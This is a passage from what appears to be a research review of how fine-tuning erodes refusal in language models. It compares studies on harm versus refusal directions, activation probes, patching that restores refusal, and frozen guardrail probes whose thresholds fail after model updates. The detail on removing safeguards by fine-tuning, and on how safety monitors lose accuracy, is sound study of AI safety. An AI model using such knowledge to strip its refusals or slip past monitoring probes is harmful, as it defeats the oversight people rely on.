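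Asif and Amiri used this quantity to describe how a model changes during training, but did not test it as a predictor. Testing that would require calculating the starting interference for several models or datasets, fine-tuning them all with the same recipe, and checking whether higher values led to more harmful compliance.

A short trial run is more practical, since Du and colleagues found that the direction turns fastest at the start. But a trial run also lets developers test the model's refusals directly, so drift is useful as a warning only if it appears before the refusals weaken. In the unpenalised run on Llama-3.1-8B, the first measurement after training began, at step 100, showed drift of 0.07, and harmful compliance had already risen from 7% to 11%.

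## Recognising harm and refusing it are separate signals

The refusal direction comes from comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. A well-aligned model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts and answers nearly all the harmless ones, so the comparison can't show whether the direction reflects that a request is harmful or that the model is about to refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguished the two by studying harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

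### Two token positions

Zhao and colleagues noticed that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the prompt lacks the chat template's closing tokens. Those tokens come after the request and add no information about it. This suggests that the model forms at least part of its refusal while processing them.

The researchers therefore recorded activations at two positions: the last token of the user's request, and the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's closing markers. They used ordinary requests without jailbreaks. Harmful requests that the model refused formed one cluster, and harmless requests that it accepted formed another. They then checked which cluster the model's mistakes resembled. One of their measures compares cosine similarities:

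$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

Each μ represents one of the two clusters. A high score means that the activation $h$ looks more like a refused harmful request. The model's mistakes changed sides between the two positions:

| Type of request | Closer cluster at the end of the request | Closer cluster at the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
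| Harmful, but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless, but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

Activations at the end of the request grouped by harmfulness, regardless of how the model responded, while those at the end of the template grouped by the model's response. Zhao and colleagues also tested neighbouring tokens, but the last token of the request was the only one where activations for both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in every model.

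They acknowledge another explanation for the second column. The end of the template might also represent harmfulness, and the model might have misjudged these requests. Clustering alone can't rule this out, so they also ran steering experiments.

### Steering the two signals apart

The harmfulness direction is the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean on harmless ones, measured at the end of the request. The refusal direction is the corresponding difference between refused and accepted requests, measured at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the cosine between them is about 0.1, an angle of about 84°. This is weak evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate concepts in the model, because a model could represent the same concept along different directions at different tokens.

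Adding either direction to the activations made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless requests. Counting refusals therefore can't distinguish the two directions either. Zhao and colleagues instead appended a question to each request: "Could this user prompt cause harm?" They told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. In this test, the word that resembles a refusal means that the request is safe. Their two examples show the pattern:

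| Request | Change to the activations | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | None | No |
| Make a cake | Add the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Make a cake | Add the refusal direction | No |
| Make a bomb | None | Certainly |
| Make a bomb | Subtract the harmfulness direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Add the refusal direction | No |

In the last row, adding the refusal direction to a request for a bomb switched the model's answer to "No". If the direction represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely. This suggests that the direction promotes refusal-like words even when they give the wrong answer.

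The third row is weaker evidence. Zhao and colleagues take it to show that the model's judgement of the cake stayed the same, but a direction that promotes the word "No" would produce that answer even if the judgement had changed. The test is good evidence that the two directions have different effects, but weaker evidence that steering towards refusal leaves the harm signal unchanged.

The harmfulness direction also varies more across categories of risk than the refusal direction does. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this could help explain emergent misalignment, because fine-tuning a model to accept one kind of harmful request may weaken a refusal signal that all the categories share.

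### The harm signal after fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. The models began answering requests they had previously refused, but their internal signal that the requests were harmful remained largely unchanged.

The surviving signal may be useful for monitoring. Their Latent Guard classifies a request by which cluster the model's internal state resembles at the end of the request, without looking at the model's answer. On jailbreaks that used persuasion against Qwen2, it classified 75% of prompts correctly, compared with 17.8% for the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. They report that Latent Guard also withstands harmful fine-tuning.

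The effect on the refusal signal is less clear. Zhao and colleagues write on their project page that harmful fine-tuning had minimal impact on both signals, but in the abstract they claim this only for the harmfulness signal. If both signals survived, fine-tuning must have broken refusal at a later step, or shifted the activations in a way that comparing clusters doesn't detect.

*HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks can suppress both the harm signal and the refusal signal before the model starts its answer. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks generally weakened the refusal signal, but some left the harm signal strong.

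An earlier study, *No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), found that the effect of fine-tuning depends on the training data. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten harmful requests with compliant answers, and another on the ten identity-shifting examples that Qi and colleagues had used to make a model adopt an obedient persona. Average harmfulness rose from nearly 1 to about 4.5 on a five-point scale in both copies.

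Leong and colleagues first traced how the original model turns a harmful request into a refusal. They paired requests such as how to make a bomb and how to make a pie. They then used activation patching, copying activations from the harmful request into the harmless one until the model's tendency to refuse returned. Information about harm reached the last token of the prompt by about layer 14 and became a refusal signal in later layers.

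They then trained probes on the original model's last-token activations and applied them to both fine-tuned versions. In the original model, the probes separated harmful and harmless requests well from about layer 14 onward. The results for the identity-shifted model were almost the same. In the model trained on harmful examples, the probes also worked well from layer 14, but their performance dropped sharply after layer 19.

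The identity-shifted model shows that safety can fail even when separation remains. It was about as harmful as the other model, yet the original probes still separated harmful from harmless prompts. The drop in the other model is harder to interpret because Leong and colleagues used probes from before fine-tuning. The upper layers may still have represented the distinction, but along a different direction.

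These results partly fit Zhao and colleagues' account. Harmful examples could change the refusal signal at the end of the template and leave the harm signal at the end of the request intact. But if the end of the template represented only refusal, the identity-shifted model's activations there should have looked the same for harmful requests as for accepted ones. The probes could still tell the two apart, so the end of the template probably carries both signals.

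### Two conflicting measurements

*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful and harmless prompts remain clearly separable after fine-tuning. But Tan and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning substantially reduces the separation, especially when the training data include harmful examples.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
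| Fine-tuning data | Harmless instructions | Alpaca with 0% to 20% harmful examples |
| Token position | Last token of the input | Average over tokens |
| Layers | Projections at every layer | Separation ratio at every layer |
| Measure of separation | Two-dimensional plots, judged by eye | Distance between group means divided by average spread |
| Result | Groups still clearly apart | Ratio lower in most layers |

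Zhang and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction and a compliance direction. The harmfulness direction is the mean activation on 100 harmless prompts minus the mean on 100 harmful ones, so a higher score means "more harmless". For the compliance direction, they gave the model harmful requests with ready-made answers, averaged the activations over each answer, and subtracted the mean for refusals from the mean for compliant answers. In the middle layers, the two directions were nearly at right angles.

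They then projected the model's activations for a set of direct harmful requests onto both directions, before and after fine-tuning on harmless data. From the middle layers onwards, the compliance score rose considerably. The harmfulness score rose only slightly, which means the model represented the requests as marginally more harmless. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on harmless data makes the model more compliant in general but leaves its ability to recognise harm intact.

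The plots support that conclusion, although they don't quantify the separation. A two-dimensional plot can show that two groups remain distinct, but it is a poor way to detect whether the distance between them has shrunk by a third.

Tan and colleagues measured the separation between harmful and harmless requests directly. It fell in most layers after fine-tuning, and fell further when the data contained more harmful examples. The share of harmful answers also rose with the share of harmful examples, from 3% after fine-tuning on harmless Alpaca data to 40% when 5% of the examples were harmful and 51% when 20% were.

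Tan and colleagues also measured refusal inside the model by converting the activations at each layer directly into text, skipping the later layers. In the aligned model, activations from about layer 20 onwards already produced refusals to nearly every harmful request. After fine-tuning with more harmful data, even the activations at layer 30 produced refusals to fewer than 20% of harmful requests. The paper calls this measure semantic separability, but it tracks refusal, so a model could score near zero and still represent every harmful request as harmful.

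### How far the methods explain the conflict

The choice of measure could explain most of the disagreement. Suppose the harm signal puts the two groups 3 standard deviations apart, and the refusal signal puts them 4 apart at right angles to that. The total distance is 5. If fine-tuning removes the refusal gap and leaves the harm gap alone, the distance falls to 3:

| Measure | Both signals present | Harm signal only |
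|---|---|---|
| Distance between the groups | 5 | 3 |
| Tan and colleagues' ratio, relative to the start | 100% | 60% |
| AUROC of a new probe | Above 0.999 | 0.98 |

The ratio falls by 40%, but a plot would still show two clear groups with a slight overlap, so both teams could be describing the same change. Tan and colleagues also found that the activations for harmful prompts became more spread out, which lowers the ratio further even if the group means don't change. They did not report how well a new probe separates the prompts after fine-tuning, which would show whether the distinction disappeared or only shrank.

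The training data probably explain some of the remaining difference. Zhang and colleagues used only harmless data, while Tan and colleagues found the largest declines with data that included harmful examples. Leong and colleagues' experiment on the same Llama-2 model is consistent with this explanation, since harmful examples disrupted the upper layers and the identity-shifting examples did not.

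However, training data can't be the whole explanation. In Tan and colleagues' plots, the two groups moved closer together and overlapped somewhat even after fine-tuning on harmless data, yet the model gave harmful answers to only 3% of harmful requests. Safety evidently stayed nearly intact despite some loss of separation, which weakens their conjecture that the loss of separation causes the loss of safety.

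The effect of token position is hard to predict. Averaging over tokens dilutes a change at only the last one, so it should make a loss of the refusal signal look smaller. But the Alpaca template that Tan and colleagues used has several tokens after the request, and the refusal signal could appear in all of them. The two studies also used different generations of Llama. Applying both measures to the same fine-tuned model, at both of Zhao and colleagues' token positions, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

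Tan and colleagues' repair method provides some causal evidence for their view. They compress the fine-tuned model by storing its numbers with fewer bits, and adjust the compression so that activations on harmful prompts move back across the aligned model's probe boundary. When 5% of the training data was harmful, the repair cut harmful answers from 40% to 8% and increased separation in most layers. But the probes were trained to separate prompts the aligned model would mostly refuse from those it would mostly answer. Moving activations across that boundary could restore the refusal signal, the harm signal or both, so the repair doesn't show which the model had lost.

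### What a separation score measures

Researchers who use a score to predict fragility have to specify which signal it measures. If the harm signal survives in models that no longer refuse, a strong harm signal before fine-tuning gives little reason to expect the refusals to last. The refusal signal is closer to the behaviour developers want to preserve, but measuring it may reveal little more than counting the model's refusals would.

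The distinction also affects how to interpret the Geometric Fragility Score. Lee and colleagues calculated their main ranking from prompts without chat formatting, using the last token of the request, where Zhao and colleagues found mainly the harm signal. With a chat template, the refusal signal dominates at the last token. The refusal gap may then add to the harm gap, which would explain why templates raised peak separation in most of the models, but not why they lowered it in Nous-Hermes.

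Zhao and colleagues' observation about the closing tokens may also explain why Llama-3.1-8B refused so rarely in Lee and colleagues' tests without a template.

Tian and colleagues did not separate harmfulness from refusal, so the large turn in their "harmfulness direction" could reflect a change in either. It therefore may not conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that the harm signal barely changes. A test set that includes harmful requests the model accepts and harmless ones it refuses would help tell the two apart.

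The connection between the two signals may matter more than the strength of either. *HARC* trains models to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions, so that recognising harm is more likely to trigger a refusal. If the harm signal usually survives fine-tuning, this coupling could preserve safety, provided it survives too. A method that improves resistance to jailbreaks doesn't necessarily make the coupling survive fine-tuning.

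Zhang and colleagues have already used the compliance signal for a forecast, though it ranks training examples and not models. For each example in a harmless dataset, they calculate

$$\text{score} = (\bar h_{\text{training answer}} - \bar h_{\text{model's own answer}})\cdot \hat v$$

where each $\bar h$ is the average activation over an answer and $\hat v$ is the compliance direction, scaled to length one. A high score means that the training answer lies further towards compliance than the answer the model would have given. To save time, they approximate the model's own answer with the activation at the last token of the prompt.

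They then fine-tuned three models on the 1,000 highest-scoring or 1,000 lowest-scoring examples, and on random samples of the same size. The table gives the share of harmful answers to one set of direct harmful requests.

| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | Random examples | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | 13% | 37% | 64% | 2% |
| Llama-3-8B, Dolly | 13% | 37% | 91% | 2% |
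| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 11% | 26% | 47% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 11% | 22% | 85% | 3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Alpaca | 10% | 26% | 46% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Dolly | 10% | 27% | 84% | 10% |

The differences are large and consistent. Fine-tuning the same model on the same number of harmless examples could make it far less safe or leave it at least roughly as safe as before, depending on which examples were used.

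Removing the riskiest examples from a larger dataset was less effective. Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 60% of the requests after training on Dolly without the riskiest fifth, compared with 79% without filtering. These results warrant some caution because the rows for Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B are identical under one competing method, which looks like a copying error.

It is also uncertain how much the compliance direction itself contributes. In Dolly, the high-scoring examples had much longer answers and were more often open-ended questions, while the low-scoring ones tended to involve classification or extracting facts from a passage. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether choosing examples by length alone would work as well. They also did not rank the same examples along the harmfulness direction, which would have directly tested which of the two signals forecasts better.

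## Six models trained on harmful examples still separate the prompts

In October 2026, *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* tested whether six aligned models from four families still separate harmful and harmless prompts internally after they stop refusing harmful ones. All six authors had worked on the Geometric Fragility Score, but their new results make separation look much less useful for predicting how easily fine-tuning breaks a model's safety.

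The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune each model on 5 to 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, with three runs for each number of examples. Before fine-tuning, the models refused 91% to 100% of harmful test prompts. After training on 100 examples, they refused 0% to 6%. Llama Guard rated 84% to 98% of the new answers unsafe, so the models were giving harmful answers, not just rewording their refusals. The researchers left out a seventh model, Mistral-7B, because it refused only 16% to 18% of the prompts before fine-tuning.

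### The ranking holds while the threshold fails

Before fine-tuning, the researchers trained linear probes on last-token activations at four depths in each aligned model, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. They then applied these probes unchanged to the fine-tuned models. Six models, four depths and three runs give 72 measurements after fine-tuning on 100 examples.

The probes' AUROC was between 0.750 and 0.995, so their scores still largely ranked the two kinds of prompts correctly. But with the probes' original thresholds, accuracy ranged from 50% to 95% and was at most 60% in 49 of the 72 cases. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy tended to be lower when fine-tuning had moved the average score further (a rank correlation of −0.80).

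These results show the pattern from the shifted-threshold example in real models. A further test, with 200 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, shows which way the scores moved. A classifier that called every prompt harmless would be right a third of the time, and in several settings the old threshold scored 33% or 34%. The harmful prompts had moved to the harmless side of the threshold, even though most of them still scored higher than the harmless ones.

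Resetting the threshold helped in many cases. The team used only harmless prompts to choose the new threshold, setting it so that about 5% of them would exceed it. Accuracy with the new threshold ranged from 45% to 97% across the four models tested. In OLMo-2-7B it was 96% to 97% at layer 9 but only 63% to 70% at layer 24. In Llama-3.1-8B the new threshold was better than the old one in eight of twelve cases and worse in the other four. Even a repaired probe only classifies prompts and doesn't make the model refuse harmful ones.

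The AUROCs above are probably somewhat too high, because the team tested each probe on the prompts it was trained on. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so a probe can easily fit the peculiarities of 400 prompts. In a test on Llama with separate training and test prompts, AUROC was between 0.824 and 0.942. Separation does survive the fine-tuning, but the lowest of these scores is barely above the 0.813 that a classifier using only word counts got on the same test.

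### Restoring refusal with the aligned model's activations

The fine-tuned models still separate harmful from harmless prompts, so the team used activation patching to find out what fine-tuning had removed. They ran the aligned and fine-tuned models on the same text and replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with the aligned model's, both for the prompt and for each word of the answer. The fine-tuned model's later layers then ran on the replaced activations.

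Refusal returned suddenly as the patch moved deeper into the network. In Llama, patching at layer 12 restored refusal for at most 5% of harmful prompts, while patching at layer 15 restored it for 77% to 91%. The other models showed similar jumps. The average depth at which at least half of the possible recovery appeared ranged from 47% of the way through the network in Tulu-3-8B to 81% in Yi-1.5-9B. Patching in the aligned model's activations from a harmless prompt had almost no effect, so the recovery depended on what the aligned model had computed about the harmful request.

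The later layers could therefore still produce a refusal if they received the right activations. The fine-tuned model's own activations at the same depth distinguished harmful from harmless prompts but didn't trigger a refusal. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

In some models, adding back a single direction was not enough to restore refusal. The team took the difference between the aligned and fine-tuned models' activations and added back only its main direction. In Llama and Yi, this achieved at most 39% of the effect of the full patch. In OLMo-2-13B, it achieved 89% at one layer and 100% at another. Adding the aligned model's refusal direction to several layers of the fine-tuned Llama restored refusal for at most 37% of harmful prompts. One such setting returned Qwen2.5-14B's refusal rate on harmful prompts to 98%, but the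 model then also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts.

Freezing the layers up to the depth at which patching works did not preserve refusal in any of the six models after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples.

### Pretrained models separate the prompts almost as well

The most important result for forecasting comes from a control experiment without harmful fine-tuning. The team trained new probes on three pretrained models and on the aligned models built from them. They gave both versions the same text, including the chat template, and tested each probe on prompts left out of its training. The ranges below cover four depths.

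| Model | AUROC, pretrained | AUROC, aligned | Gain at the same layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.915–0.944 | 0.958–0.972 | 0.027–0.043 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.907–0.944 | 0.946–0.976 | 0.032–0.038 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.931–0.943 | 0.961–0.972 | 0.026–0.030 |

Word counts alone separated these prompts with scores of 0.834 to 0.846. Most of the separation in an aligned model therefore either comes from the wording of the prompts or was there before alignment.

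AUROC understates the contribution of alignment because its scale is compressed near 1. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, we can convert AUROC to Cohen's d with the formula from the earlier worked example. Then d is about 1.4 for word counts, 1.9 to 2.2 for the pretrained models and 2.3 to 2.8 for the aligned models. Alignment adds roughly half a standard deviation, which is a real but small part of the total.

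This makes it doubtful that the measure could rank aligned models by fragility. The pretrained models score above 0.9 without any safety training. If separation reflected how durable a model's safety training is, they should score close to 0.5. The aligned models all fall in a narrow range, from 0.946 to 0.976, and OLMo-2-7B's score varies across that whole range depending on the layer. With 200 prompts of each kind, the sampling error on an AUROC of 0.96 is about ±0.02, although comparing models on the same prompts reduces it somewhat.

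The models did differ in fragility. The next table shows the smallest number of harmful examples that cut each model's refusal to 20% or less, and the GFS of the four models that Lee and colleagues also scored.

| Model | Harmful examples needed | AUROC, aligned | GFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.958–0.972 | 1.597 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 5 | Not measured | 0.962 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 10 (5 in one run of three) | 0.961–0.972 | Not measured |
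| Qwen2.5-14B | 10 (in two runs of three) | Not measured | 1.899 |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 25 | Not measured | 2.285 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 0.946–0.976 | Not measured |

Llama lost its refusals after 5 examples and OLMo-2-7B kept its refusals after 10, yet their AUROCs are nearly the same. The result for OLMo-2-13B is less certain, because neither 5 nor 10 examples was enough to remove its refusals in a separate set of runs.

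GFS does worse than that here, because it ranks the models backwards. Tulu has the highest score of the four but lasted longest, while Yi has the lowest and was among the first to fail. With only four models, an exact reversal would happen by chance about one time in twelve. The type of training data also matters, since this test used harmful examples and Tulu lost most of its refusals after only five examples in Lee and colleagues' test with harmless data. Even so, GFS does not measure fragility in general if its relationship to fragility reverses when the data change.

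Tulu and Llama were built from the same pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, so the difference in how long their safety lasted must come from their later training. A measurement that mostly reflects the pretrained model would be a poor way to detect that difference.

### How far the pretrained comparison can be trusted

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Base LLMs refuse too* that some pretrained models already refuse harmful requests, though less often than chat models do. In Gemma-2-9B and a small Qwen model, the same refusal direction controlled refusal before and after chat training. In the original LLaMA 7B, however, chat training appeared to add new refusal mechanisms. LLaMA's training data predate ChatGPT, whereas later models may have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's answers on the web.

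The pretrained Llama and OLMo models in the control may therefore have had some safety behaviour. This possibility weakens the claim that separation is unrelated to refusal, but it doesn't make separation a good predictor of how easily fine-tuning breaks safety, because the aligned models refused nearly everything in the test and their separation was only slightly greater than the pretrained models'.

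Jain and colleagues' earlier finding that pretrained Llama-2 had no clear clusters seems to conflict with the control, but the two results use different measures. Distances to the group means include variation in topic, style and everything else in the activation. A probe can detect a small, consistent difference between harmful and harmless prompts despite that variation. Alignment may have made this difference large enough to see in the distances without making it much easier for a probe to find.

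Alignment can also change a model's internals in ways that similar AUROCs don't show. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that after refusal was ablated, fully aligned models still produced far fewer harmful answers, even though they no longer explicitly refused. Alignment had evidently changed how the models generate harmful text as well as when they refuse. This change could matter more for fragility than separation does, but a probe on the prompt would largely miss it.

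### Probes can learn the dataset

The control used harmful and harmless prompts from the same collection, PKU-SafeRLHF. The researchers avoided the more common comparison of harmful requests from AdvBench with everyday instructions from Alpaca. Word counts alone separate those two sets with an AUROC of 0.992, so a probe that does well on them may have learned little about harm.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset. The probes' accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same datasets, but a simple classifier based on words and short phrases usually exceeded 95% too. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, reached 94% to 98%.

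The researchers then rewrote harmful prompts to make them harmless while keeping their structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When the researchers reworded the same harmless content to change its instructional style, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100% in the cases they tested, because the probes had learned to associate harm with a way of phrasing requests.

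Probes trained on one pair of datasets also caught only 0% to 43% of the harmful requests in two others. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence that the probes don't capture harmfulness, but accuracy at a fixed threshold can't establish that, because the probes may still rank harmful requests above harmless ones. AUROC on the new datasets would have measured that ranking.

They also compared pretrained and instruction-tuned models. Accuracy on harmful prompts from an unfamiliar dataset was low in both:

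| Model | Same datasets, pretrained | Same datasets, instruction-tuned | New dataset, pretrained | New dataset, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.2% | 99.6% | 33.1% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6% | 99.5% | 46.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.6% | 99.6% | 45.7% | 43.4% |

The choice of prompts changed the result by more than 50 percentage points, while instruction tuning changed it by at most 5. A separation score calculated on one dataset could easily depend more on the dataset than on the model.

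When Wang and colleagues asked three instruction-tuned models whether prompts were safe, the models classified at least 96% of them correctly in each of four datasets. The probes therefore failed to detect a distinction that the models could use.

Probes do detect more than vocabulary when the prompts are better chosen. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) used XSTest, which pairs questions such as how to kill a Python process with questions such as how to kill a person, so the alarming words appear in both groups. Probes on four pretrained models reached an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. New probes on the instruction-tuned versions scored 0.016 to 0.052 higher, so pretrained models separate the prompts nearly as well as instruction-tuned ones even when the words reveal little about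 which prompts are harmful.

The probes' advantage over the text classifier was smaller on an independent set of prompts, where probes on the pretrained models scored between 0.669 and 0.840 and the text classifier scored 0.640. These probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so they respond partly to how harmful a prompt sounds.

### Frozen probes after other updates

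A company may keep using an old probe after updating its model, so whether frozen probes still work matters in practice as well as to researchers. Sahoo and colleagues warned that their toxicity classifier showed little sign of failing when they disturbed its inputs. Its accuracy fell to about 52%, but its average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and it was more than 80% confident in 72% of its errors. Real updates usually damage a probe's ranking of prompts much less than those artificial disturbances did.

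In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for four safety-related tasks on two aligned models, then compressed or fine-tuned the models. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of measurements after LoRA fine-tuning, 54% after LoRA combined with compression, and only 2% after compression alone. For harmfulness probes, the rate was 36% across all updates, with a median drop of 0.024. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so in most cases the models still represented the distinction, but in a different way.

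Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found even more stable rankings when developers released new versions of their models. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the probe to the next version. Across 18 comparisons, AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. But in ten comparisons the probe flagged at least twice the share of harmless prompts it had before, and in another it flagged less than half. In the worst case, the share rose from 1% to 15%.

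The errors went in both directions. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the share of harmful prompts that the probe detected fell from 74% to 37%, while AUROC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. The update also changed how the model handles long texts, so the new weights may not be the only cause.

Changes in the average and spread of the scores account for most of these failures. For the nine updates in the second half of their study, Shire and Kim adjusted the old scores on harmless prompts to match the new average and spread. In 90% of 63 comparisons, this adjustment reproduced the change in false alarms to within a factor of 1.5.

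The two studies differ on how often the ranking gets worse, possibly because their methods differ. Duan measured the last token of the prompt and trained each probe on at most a few hundred examples, while Shire and Kim averaged over tokens and used 3,200. Averaging may dilute changes in the refusal signal. Nobody has yet applied both methods to the same fine-tuned models.

Shire and Kim's result also affects how to interpret the threshold failures in the six harmfully fine-tuned models, because ordinary updates, including those meant to improve a model, move probe scores too. A large shift therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost safety, and developers who used it as a warning would get many false alarms.

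The same caution applies to rotation. Tsatsos found that the direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17° to 34° after instruction tuning and by 30° to 35° after distillation (here, training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning). The old probes worked almost as well as before, and the size of the turn did not predict how well they worked. He also built 38 comparison directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and these turned by similar amounts after distillation. Some of the drift reported in studies of the refusal direction may therefore be a general effect of training, and a comparison like this would make those studies easier to interpret.

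## Where a hundred harmless examples break refusal

Unlike harmful training examples, harmless ones don't show a model how to answer dangerous requests, so it is less obvious why they should weaken refusal. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that safety training mainly builds a route from the model's internal representation of harm to words of refusal. On this account, ordinary fine-tuning disrupts the end of that route, near the output, but leaves the representation of harm intact.

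They started from the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They gave one copy of each model extra safety training on 256 examples, and another copy extra safety training on about 10,000 harmful prompts with refusals written by GPT-4o. They then fine-tuned every version for five passes over harmless Alpaca examples. With 100 examples and all weights trainable, this took only 25 updates. The table shows the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer. ASAM is a training method that favours weights where small changes barely raise the error.

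| Model | Before | All weights, 100 examples | ASAM, 100 | LoRA, 100 | All weights, 5,000 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 63.3% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 77.6% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 42.1% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 32.7% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |
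| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 18.7% | 0.1% | 69.4% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 24.5% | 2.5% | 57.6% | 16.7% |

The extra safety training removed the models' initial compliance with harmful requests but did not reliably make refusal last. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples with all weights trainable, both models that had received 256 safety examples were less safe than the released versions. The larger safety set helped Llama but not Qwen. Compliance also rose from 0% to 67% in a Llama trained with DPO.

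Guo and colleagues describe the accompanying loss of general ability as mild. This is fair for Qwen, whose released version fell from 74.3% to 69.7% on the MMLU exam questions. But Llama fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, losing almost a third of its advantage over the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen is therefore the better evidence that safety is unusually fragile.

The LoRA results differ sharply from those of Lee and colleagues, whose Llama-3.1-8B complied with every harmful prompt after LoRA training on 100 Alpaca examples. The two teams used different settings, and their Llama models started from different compliance rates. We can evidently predict little about the damage from the number of harmless examples unless we also know the training settings.

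A common explanation for the damage is gradient conflict, meaning that some harmless examples push the weights in the same direction as harmful ones. Guo and colleagues tested this by using two published ranking methods to choose the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. Llama's rate of unsafe answers still ranged from 53% to 71%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. Conflict therefore affects how much safety the model loses, but avoiding it by these methods doesn't prevent the loss. The choice of examples mattered much more in *DataShield*, where fine-tuning on the lowest-scoring harmless examples left most models at least as safe as before.

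### Fisher information and sharpness

To find out where the change happens, Guo and colleagues measured how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. The standard tool is the Fisher information matrix:

$$F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\top\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ measures how that probability responds to each weight. For a small change $\Delta$ in the weights, the model's distribution over answers moves by about

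$$D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{\theta+\Delta}\right)\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

Each eigenvector of $F$ is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue measures how sensitive the output is to changes in that direction. A step of length 0.1 along an eigenvector changes the output by 1 if the eigenvalue is 200, but by 0.01 if it is 2. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness.

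Guo and colleagues calculated a separate matrix for each block, meaning one weight matrix in one layer. They used 100 harmful prompts with refusals, and 100 science questions with correct answers as a comparison. They report three main findings:

- **Concentration.** In the model before extra safety training, the top direction in each block accounted for 49.1% of the total over the 64 largest eigenvalues for refusals, pooled across blocks, and 27.1% for science questions. In layer 30 of 32, the figures were 71.8% and 22.3%.
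- **Flattening.** The extra safety training reduced the sharpness for refusals by roughly a factor of 100 in most layers.
- **Re-sharpening.** After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, sharpness for refusals rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's down-projection, the matrix that writes the MLP's result back into the residual stream. The rise for science questions was about 1.2-fold. In the middle layers, sharpness for refusals kept falling.

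The first finding may depend heavily on how similar the answers are. Refusals resemble one another far more than answers to science questions do, so their gradients should also point in similar directions. Testing harmless prompts that all have nearly the same answer would be a useful control. The contrast is also smaller by another measure, with an estimated rank of 8 for refusals and 11 for science.

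### Sharpness may be measuring fit

The other two findings have a more serious problem. Fisher information averages over answers drawn from the model, but Guo and colleagues used one fixed refusal per prompt, which gives the "empirical Fisher" instead. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) shows that the empirical Fisher does not generally measure curvature. The two versions agree when the model's distribution matches the one that produced the answers, but can otherwise differ greatly.

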